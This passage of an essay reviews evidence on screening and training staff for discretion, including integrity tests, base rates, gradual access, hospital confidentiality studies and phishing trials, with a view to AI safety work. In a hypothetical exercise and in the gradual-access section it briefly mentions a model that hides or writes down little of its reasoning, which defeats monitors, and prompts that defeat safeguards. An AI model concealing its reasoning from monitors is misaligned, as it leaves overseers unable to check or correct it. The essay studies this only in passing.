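The figures for job performance are lower than psychologists used to believe. If an employer hires only high scorers, the people it can observe are too similar to show the test's full value, so researchers adjust the correlation between scores and performance upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had adjusted too much, because many studies tested existing employees whose employers had not used that test to hire them. Some specialists dispute this and would put the figures higher. SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability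 the Best Predictor of Job Performance* reports that, in the new estimates, structured interviews may predict performance better than intelligence tests do.

The difference between the last two rows is important for an employer worried about leaks. Integrity tests predict the misconduct that people admit to much better than the misconduct that employers record. One likely reason is that people who admit past thefts on a test will also admit them in a survey. Employers miss a lot of misconduct, so their records may understate the tests' value, but someone who leaks secrets probably won't admit it. Van Iddekinge and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.15 between integrity tests and job performance, about half of Sackett's figure. The correlation was 0.27 in studies by the companies that publish the tests and 0.12 in studies by other researchers.

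None of these methods measures discretion directly. The National Research Council quotes an earlier finding that no literature connects integrity tests with the kinds of misconduct that matter in national security. The tests may still have some connection to such misconduct, because people who commit one kind of misconduct are more likely to commit others, but a punctual, scrupulously honest employee can still gossip.

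An employer could write a situational judgment test about discretion. For example, it could ask candidates what they would say if a friend at another laboratory had heard that the company's new model hides its reasoning, and asked over dinner whether this was true. Most candidates can guess which answer the employer wants, and Teixeira would surely have known not to choose one that involved photographing documents at home. The test could still identify people who don't realise that a casual remark may reveal something. It would be fairer if speaking up were the right answer to some questions.

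### Why a good test would still accuse mostly innocent people

Even an accurate test has trouble with rare behaviour. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 employees will leak something serious. A test catches 80% of leakers and wrongly flags 16% of everyone else, so it finds 8 leakers and also accuses about 158 people who would never have leaked. The share of flagged people who are leakers is

$$\frac{0.8\times 10}{0.8\times 10+0.16\times 990}\approx 4.8\%.$$

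The National Research Council made a similar calculation for the polygraph in 2003. It imagined 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the spies, about 1,606 people would fail, 1,598 of them loyal. The error rates are almost the same as in the first example, but because spies are a tenth as common, only 0.5% of those who fail are spies. Examiners could set the test to flag fewer people, so that only about 40 loyal employees fail, but then 8 of the 10 spies would pass.

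The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains that screening examiners have to ask broad questions about the past, and that the examiner and the person being tested may disagree about what counts as a truthful answer. The problem is worse with job applicants, because examiners must also infer future conduct from the answers. American clearance rules forbid officials to act against someone solely because of a polygraph reading.

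This arithmetic is a strong argument against treating a flag as proof, but a weaker one against using a test to choose among applicants. In the first example, about 834 people pass, and only 2 of them will leak. A team of 50 picked at random from those who pass has about a 12% chance of including a leaker, compared with 40% for a team picked from all 1,000. An employer with plenty of good applicants might happily reject one innocent person in six to reduce the risk that much, but a laboratory looking for one of the few people who understand a particular safety problem could not.

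However, nobody has a test that accurate. Suppose, generously, that the 10 leakers are the 1% of staff most inclined to misconduct in general, and that scores and inclinations again follow bell curves. An integrity test with a correlation of 0.15, set to flag the same number of innocent people, would catch about 3 leakers. With a correlation of 0.42, it would catch 5 or 6. Catching 8 would take a correlation a little above 0.6, far higher than any in the table.

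### References and small trials of trust

NSABB saw more value in a person's work history and recommended that laboratories contact previous employers personally instead of relying on letters of reference. Specific questions to those employers are useful for judging discretion. What confidential information did this person have? Did they ever tell you something they shouldn't have? Did they ever tell you about a problem that other people were keeping quiet about?

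Referees know only about leaks someone discovered, and they may have a quarrel with the candidate. OpenAI's managers and Aschenbrenner's former colleagues would presumably describe his discretion very differently, so an employer should ask both sides what he shared. The interview also provides some evidence, even if the interviewer sets no trap. A candidate who describes a difficult project without revealing a former employer's secrets has shown a little discretion.

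An employer could also share something minor in confidence and see whether it gets out. Passing a few such trials is weak evidence of discretion, because someone who repeats one confidence in ten has a 59% chance of keeping five in a row. It would take about 30 trials before such a person's chance of passing them all fell below 5%. The employer would also have to hear about every leak, and people may treat small secrets differently from large ones. Someone who chats about the office party may keep quiet about a pathogen. Teixeira apparently shared secrets because they were impressive, so a minor one might not have tempted him.

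The National Research Council reports a long-standing concern that screening which feels intrusive or unfair could create the disgruntled employees it is meant to exclude, although there is no clear evidence that this happens. Inventing secrets to catch people out would make screening feel more intrusive and unfair, so it is better to look at how people handle the real confidences that come with a job.

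### Gradual access

Granting access gradually lets a manager use those confidences to assess the person who receives them. A new tester of a homework assistant might learn its launch date in the first month, the results of its safety tests in the third, and the prompts that defeat its safeguards only when the work requires them. At each stage, the manager can see whether the tester asks before forwarding a file, reports their own mistakes, and objects when a restriction prevents someone from fixing a real problem.

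This approach doesn't depend on an accurate prediction, because a wrong one does little harm at first. It also produces evidence about the relevant behaviour in the setting where it matters. Teixeira's case shows the opposite approach. His job maintaining a top-secret network also let him read the intelligence on it. The Air Force Inspector General noted that technicians need access to the system but not to its contents.

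Gradual access has drawbacks. People who see only part of a project can't always find what is wrong with it, as Thomas Kwa's experience at MIRI suggests. Gradual access also does little to stop someone patient. Linwei Ding had worked at Google for about three years before he began copying its documents, and most employers would have trusted him fully by then. Access also tends to grow without shrinking, because managers notice when a colleague can't open a file but overlook excess access.

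Any test can also make an employer complacent. The National Research Council repeats a warning from SIOP, the American society of occupational psychologists, that theft might increase if a company introduces an integrity test and then removes its security cameras because it thinks it has solved the problem.

### Continuing observation

People change after they are hired, so some of the most useful evidence comes from their time on the job. The National Research Council reviewed research on insiders who did serious harm and found that few acted on a sudden impulse. Most gave signs beforehand, though untrained colleagues were likely to miss them. Teixeira fits this pattern, except that his colleagues did notice the signs.

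Research on warning signs usually starts with people who did something terrible and looks back for clues. Many other employees are angry, curious or short of money and never harm anyone, so the base-rate problem applies to warning signs as well as tests. A conversation or narrower access is a safer first response. It also makes people more willing to report concerns, since Teixeira's colleagues kept quiet partly because they expected an excessive reaction.

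American airline pilots have a milder system for problems such as stress and conflicts between colleagues. A pilot who is worried about a colleague can go to a committee of trained union volunteers. The committee is independent of the airline, keeps the matter confidential and can refer the colleague to a mental health professional. It also keeps no written records, and copying that practice would be a mistake when someone may be leaking. Teixeira's unit wrote memos about three of the four incidents, and security officials could have seen the pattern if anyone had sent them copies.

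Automatic records, such as a log of who printed what, might also have drawn attention to Teixeira without requiring a colleague to report him. But companies should monitor only how people handle sensitive material. If they also read private messages for signs of disloyalty, employees with concerns will stop writing them down.

### Bias and the risk of punishing dissent

People with foreign ties would be overrepresented among the 158 people wrongly accused in the example. American clearance rules ban discrimination by race, religion, national origin and other characteristics, but they also treat some foreign contacts and property as a concern. Some evidence supports this. In an analysis of Americans who committed espionage, cited by the National Research Council, 58% of the small number who began after 1990 had relatives or close friends abroad. But millions of Americans have relatives abroad,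 and almost none of them are spies. Many leading AI researchers work outside the country of their birth, so a rule based on foreign ties would exclude a lot of good researchers to catch very few leakers.

A manager who rates "discretion" informally may also favor quiet people, or people they see as similar to themselves. A structured interview reduces this bias by asking every candidate the same questions, but only if the scoring criteria distinguish reserve from good judgment.

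Screening can also penalise dissent directly. Some integrity tests include questions about social conformity and trouble with authority. NSABB's list of desirable characteristics included a positive attitude towards security measures. On that criterion, an unsympathetic manager could count Aschenbrenner's memo on OpenAI's weak security against him, although he was asking for more security. The same manager might also object that he had not signed the staff letter supporting Altman, which is a sign of independence but not evidence about whether he can keep a secret.

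An employer can check for this by comparing how often it rejects or restricts people who have raised concerns and people who haven't. It can also let someone outside the management chain review each decision. The government's screening of pathogen researchers shows why appeals matter. By 2009 it had rejected 192 of 31,349 applications for access. Of the rejected applicants, 58 appealed and 22 won, even though they could challenge only factual errors. Since searches of official records produced these errors, a manager's opinion of someone's discretion needs at least as much review.

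## Hospital confidentiality, phishing tests and whether discretion can be taught

An employer that can't predict which applicants will be discreet may still be able to teach discretion to the people it hires. Hospitals are a useful source of evidence because their staff have a strict duty of confidentiality and spend the day talking where strangers can hear them.

Ubel, Zell and colleagues (1995), in *Elevator talk*, sent four observers to ride the lifts of five American hospitals and listen to the staff. The observers heard 39 inappropriate remarks on 36 (13.9%) of the 259 trips where people had a chance to talk. Eighteen of the remarks broke a patient's confidentiality, so this happened on at most 7% of the trips. In ten remarks, clinicians cast doubt on their own ability or willingness to give good care. Others disparaged the hospital's care in general or insulted patients. Doctors took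 part in 15 of the remarks and nurses in 10, so long professional training did not guarantee discretion.

Some of these remarks should have been made to someone else. *Comments heard in elevators troubling* (1996), a newsletter article about the study, quotes someone who said that a man "must have been on drugs last night" because he couldn't read a chart. If the man was a colleague and the speaker meant it, the speaker should have told a supervisor instead of saying it in an elevator. Teaching staff to say nothing at all would have reduced the number of inappropriate remarks without making patients any safer.

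*Confidentiality breaches in clinical practice* (Beltran-Aroca, Girela-Lopez and colleagues, 2016) covers a single large Spanish hospital over a much longer period. Between 2010 and 2014, nearly a hundred medical students recorded the breaches they saw during their placements. They saw 520 in 33,157 hours, an estimated one every 62.5 hours. In more than half, patient data reached colleagues who were not treating the patient, or people from outside the hospital. Most breaches were apparently unintentional. But almost a tenth were severe breaches that a student saw the same person commit more than once, which suggests that some staff needed more than general advice.

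### Attempts to reduce breaches in hospitals

Beltran-Aroca and colleagues attribute 11% of the breaches to the hospital's buildings, equipment or organisation. In *Keeping medical information safe and confidential*, a set of interviews with Israeli doctors, one doctor gives the example of twice-daily visits to patients in shared rooms, where the patient in the next bed hears everything. A discreet doctor can speak quietly but still has to ask the questions.

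*Building an ethical environment improves patient privacy and satisfaction* describes a hospital emergency department that, between 2008 and 2010, rearranged its space, controlled who could enter, trained its staff and encouraged them to ask for advice on ethical questions. Privacy improved, but because all of these changes were made over the same two years, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the training.

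*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) provides a better test of a single measure. In the first seven months of 2018, the monitoring system of a large academic medical centre detected 444 employees opening, without permission, the records of patients they were not treating. The centre emailed 219 of them the same night to say that it had noticed and that such access violated the patient's privacy. It did not contact the other 225. Four of the employees it warned (2%) did it again during the study, compared with 90 of the others (40%).

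The effect is very large, and it was measured from computer logs of what people did, not from what they said they would do. But Jiang and colleagues call the trial nonrandomised while also writing that the centre chose at random whom to warn, so it isn't clear how comparable the two groups were. One of the three researchers also has a potential conflict of interest, as an employee of Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records.

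The email also taught people very little. Most of them presumably knew that they shouldn't look, and they learned only that the hospital could see them. Of the 326 repeat violations by people who received no warning, 313 involved the same patient as before, so these employees were probably curious about a particular person. If a warned employee then asked a friend on the ward how that patient was doing, the system would not have recorded it.

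An AI company could easily copy the method for files by sending a same-day message to anyone who opens a folder unrelated to their work. Jack Teixeira's unit also told him twice to stop, but he had little reason to think anyone was checking. The method can't help with conversations, because no computer logs them.

### What phishing tests measure

A phishing email tricks people into opening a dangerous link or giving away a password. Many companies send their staff harmless imitations and show a training page to anyone who falls for one. Because companies can count the clicks, researchers have tested this training on thousands of people during their ordinary work.

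Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, report a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, which runs hospitals and clinics. The organisation randomly divided the employees into five groups, and each employee received one simulated phishing email in each of eight months during 2023. In one group, people who clicked saw only an error message. In the other four, they saw training pages that were either plain text or an interactive exercise, and either general or about the email they had just fallen for.

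On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of people fell for a message about their Outlook password, while 31% fell for one about a change to the holiday policy.

An attacker often needs only one person to click. If a phishing email fools 20% of untrained readers and ten of them receive it, the chance that at least one clicks is about 89%, assuming they decide independently. Training that lowers each person's chance of clicking to 18.3% reduces this only to about 87%.

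One reason for the small effect is that hardly anyone read the training. More than half of the sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive session were about 19% less likely to click on a later simulated phishing email than those who were given one and didn't finish it. They may have been more careful to begin with, but people who finished the plain text version did no better than those who abandoned it, which is some evidence that the interactive exercise itself helped.

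The organisation also required every employee to take a security course once a year. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked on simulated phishing links.

An earlier trial had an even more discouraging result. For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun worked with a large company that sent imitation phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for one. Separately, some saw a warning above the email that it looked suspicious. In the table, a dangerous action means doing more than clicking, such as entering a password.

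| What employees saw | Clicks | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| No training page | 3,087 | 2,155 |
| Training page | 3,593 | 2,730 |
| No warning | 3,964 | 2,994 |
| Short warning | 1,427 | 998 |
| Detailed warning | 1,289 | 893 |

People with the training page did worse. Lain and colleagues suspect it gave them a false sense of security, because 43% of those who remembered the page in a later questionnaire said it had made them feel safe. The warnings worked much better, and a detailed explanation was not significantly more effective than one short sentence.

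In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues from the same ETH Zurich group tested which part of phishing training works. A company sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. This time the training did help, but a message that warned of consequences, with no advice on spotting phishing, worked at least as well. The researchers concluded that people benefit from the reminder and not from the content. Requiring the most susceptible employees to complete the training did not significantly improve their results, and neither did rewarding people for reporting suspicious emails.

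This evidence suggests that most people who fall for phishing already know about it but are busy and not thinking about it when the email arrives. The same is probably true of hospital staff who talk about patients in lifts. A doctor who does this would very likely pass a written test on confidentiality.

### Ethics courses and teaching about dual-use research

Universities have taught research ethics for decades, and evaluations of these courses are more encouraging. Antes and colleagues (2009) combined 26 evaluations and found a modest benefit on average. The more successful courses were interactive, used cases and let people practise making decisions. Watts and colleagues (2017) reviewed 66 studies and found that newer courses did better than older ones. But most of the studies measured test answers or attitudes, and few tracked what people did at work afterwards. The phishing courses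 would probably have looked good too if researchers had judged them by a quiz at the end. Ho and colleagues note that earlier studies of security courses did find higher quiz scores, although the gains disappeared within months.

Self-reports have a similar weakness. *Research integrity in practice*, a 2026 study of researchers who discussed ethical dilemmas together, quotes a doctoral student who "would like to think" that hearing about integrity often had made them more alert. This is not evidence that the student behaved differently. Another participant gave a more concrete example, saying that such discussions were part of the reason their team had decided to conduct fewer interviews.

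Teaching can also backfire. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* describes an intervention that failed in its main aim of discouraging bad research habits and, if anything, seemed to make people better at rationalising them. It also cites work in which ethics training left people overconfident in their ability to handle problems. Such overconfidence is particularly worrying for discretion, because someone newly certified in handling secrets may feel entitled to decide alone which ones to share.

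In biology, habits seem to be more of a problem than attitudes. Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, surveyed 127 life scientists at an American university and asked 33 of them, chosen at random, about the release of dangerous information. Of those who answered, 93% agreed at least slightly that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider this risk in their own work. Yet among students, postdoctoral researchers and other staff below faculty level, only 4 of 22 considered it as often as they thought a typical scientist should. The most common answer was that they never or almost never considered it.

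Only 7% had received any formal teaching mainly about this risk. Among the people Greene and colleagues asked about laboratory accidents, 70% had received formal teaching mainly about those. The groups were small, so the percentages are rough. But *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports something similar in Switzerland, where graduate students said their education had not covered misuse, even when it covered scientific integrity and laboratory safety.

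These surveys found little teaching in the places they covered, but they can't establish that more of it would change what scientists publish. The best argument that it might is that many of these scientists had apparently never considered the risks, whereas almost every office worker has heard of phishing. People can't act on a danger they don't recognise, so a first lesson could help these scientists more than yet another lesson on suspicious emails would help office workers.

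### Methods that seem to help

Practice on realistic cases has the most support, though much of that support comes from tests. People have to apply a rule when they work through a case, and an instructor can see where they misunderstand it. *Building research capacity in Botswana* describes a research ethics course whose teachers emailed one case a week for six weeks and returned individual comments. A small safety team could easily do the same.

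Feedback can work even when it is delayed. In the second Zurich trial, training worked as well the day after a mistake as immediately after it, perhaps when people had more time for it. But people do need feedback, and in conversation they usually don't get any. Someone who reveals too much at dinner seldom learns what the listener did with the information, so people can be indiscreet for years while believing they are good at keeping secrets.

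Repeating the lesson also seems sensible if much of the benefit comes from the reminder. But *America COMPETES at 5 years*, an analysis of training plans at research-intensive American universities, found that 86% taught research ethics only once. For safety staff, a sentence at the top of a sensitive document, or a brief word before a conference about what they can discuss, might do more than a long annual course. Like the warnings in the first Zurich trial, these reminders would reach people just before they could make the mistake. Companies should use them sparingly, because people soon stop noticing a warning that appears on everything.

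Rules have to be clear enough to apply under pressure. The medical centre in the email trial had a fairly simple rule that staff could not open the records of relatives, friends or colleagues without prior written authorisation. Safety staff often have no rule this clear, as the dispute over OpenAI's contacts with outside evaluators showed. Training can't make up for this, because an instructor can't teach staff limits that their managers haven't set.

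People need someone to ask when no rule settles the matter. Greene and colleagues recommend that training tell scientists exactly whom to call and make sure they feel safe doing so. The critics who proposed a hotline for biosecurity newcomers wanted to meet the same need. Some evidence suggests that people will use such a service if it is easy. In the first Zurich trial, the company added a button for reporting suspicious emails, and employees were still using it steadily after 15 months. A second filter and a few specialists handled the reports, and only about one and a half a day needed a person's attention. Questions about hazardous research would take much longer to answer, but there would be far fewer of them.

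Asking early makes the answer easier to follow. Scientists surveyed by Greene and colleagues expected information risks to be a mild burden when designing a project and a much heavier one when writing it up. Trainees should therefore learn to ask when choosing a project, before a year's work and a possible publication depend on the answer.

People probably learn much of their discretion by watching senior colleagues. This can help, because an experienced person can explain why they left a detail out of a talk, or let a trainee sit in on a difficult call with a company. But trainees learn bad habits the same way. In the Spanish hospital, medical students watched staff take part in breaches, and about half of those staff were doctors. None of the American universities required laboratory heads to take part in their trainees' ethics teaching. An employer that wants to teach discretion should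 start with its managers, and watch for those who pass on needless secrecy as well as those who gossip.

### An exercise for a trainee

Suppose Maya has just joined a nonprofit that tests AI models before release. She has learned under a confidentiality agreement that one developer's next model writes down hardly any of its reasoning. At a conference dinner she meets Tom, a university researcher who is about to spend a year building a safety monitor that depends on that model's written reasoning. He asks her whether this sounds like a good plan.

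Maya could reply that she can't discuss that developer's models and suggest that Tom talk to the developer before he starts. In the morning she would tell her manager, who could ask the developer for permission to warn him. This keeps her promise, and Tom loses little by waiting a week before starting a year of work. However, her refusal may make him suspicious unless she is known to give the same answer about every developer.

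She could also talk only about what is already public. Several companies have published evidence that newer models write out less of their reasoning, and she could mention this and ask how Tom's monitor would cope with such a model. Tom would immediately get useful advice that she could have given before she took the job. But he knows where she works and may guess why she chose that subject. This option is better when everyone in the field is already discussing the trend than when a rival developer would learn something valuable from the hint.

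Both answers are defensible. It would be wrong to tell Tom the test result "just between us", but it would also be wrong to protect the secret by saying the plan sounds great, because that would let him waste a year on a monitor that won't work.

The instructor should ask Maya to say her reply aloud instead of choosing one from a list. A colleague playing Tom then writes down everything he inferred from it, including guesses based on her pauses. Maya finds out within a minute what she gave away, which she would probably never learn after a real dinner. The instructor can then change the facts. If a hospital already relies on Tom's monitor, or if Maya's manager has ignored the same concern twice, waiting for permission becomes much harder to defend, and she has to work out who else she could tell.

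Results from such exercises should not affect decisions about promotion or access. UC San Diego Health promised its employees that their phishing results would not affect their jobs. Without a similar promise, trainees will give the safest answer they can think of, and the instructor will learn little about their judgment.

### Applying this evidence to AI safety

None of these trials tested information-hazard training for AI safety or biosecurity, so any conclusion about such training has to rely on comparisons with other kinds of work.

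The hospital evidence applies best to AI work when the secret is easy to recognise. A nurse knows that a diagnosis is private, and a safety researcher knows that an unreleased model's test results are confidential. People in both jobs usually reveal such secrets because they forget where they are or enjoy telling a good story. Reminders and better arrangements, such as a private room for calls, will probably help in an AI company for the same reasons as in a hospital.

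Phishing is a less exact comparison because the right response to an imitation email is always not to click, and anyone who is unsure can safely ignore it. A researcher whose work includes talking to outside evaluators can't ignore every question they are unsure about. A trial that counted only disclosures would reward people for telling their colleagues too little, so a fair trial would also have to count the times they withheld something the listener needed.

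The hardest part of the work is recognising that an apparently harmless fact is a capability insight, or that a hint would single out one idea among many. Neither the hospital comparison nor the phishing comparison covers this skill. Trainees may actually lack the knowledge it requires, so teaching could help more than it did with phishing. But experts often disagree about the answers, and an instructor with strong opinions could train a whole group to make the same mistake.

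AI safety organisations could test fairly cheaply whether discretion can be taught. They could randomly assign new staff to take a course either at once or six months later. During those six months, colleagues posing as visitors or conference guests would talk to both groups. Staff would know that such exercises happened, but not when. Afterwards, the colleagues would record what they had learned and whether anyone had passed on a warning that they should have.

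The main obstacle is recruiting enough people. Suppose untrained staff let something slip in 14% of these conversations, and the course halves this rate. If each person had one conversation, a trial would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most safety organisations are much smaller, so several employers and fellowships would have to pool their trainees.
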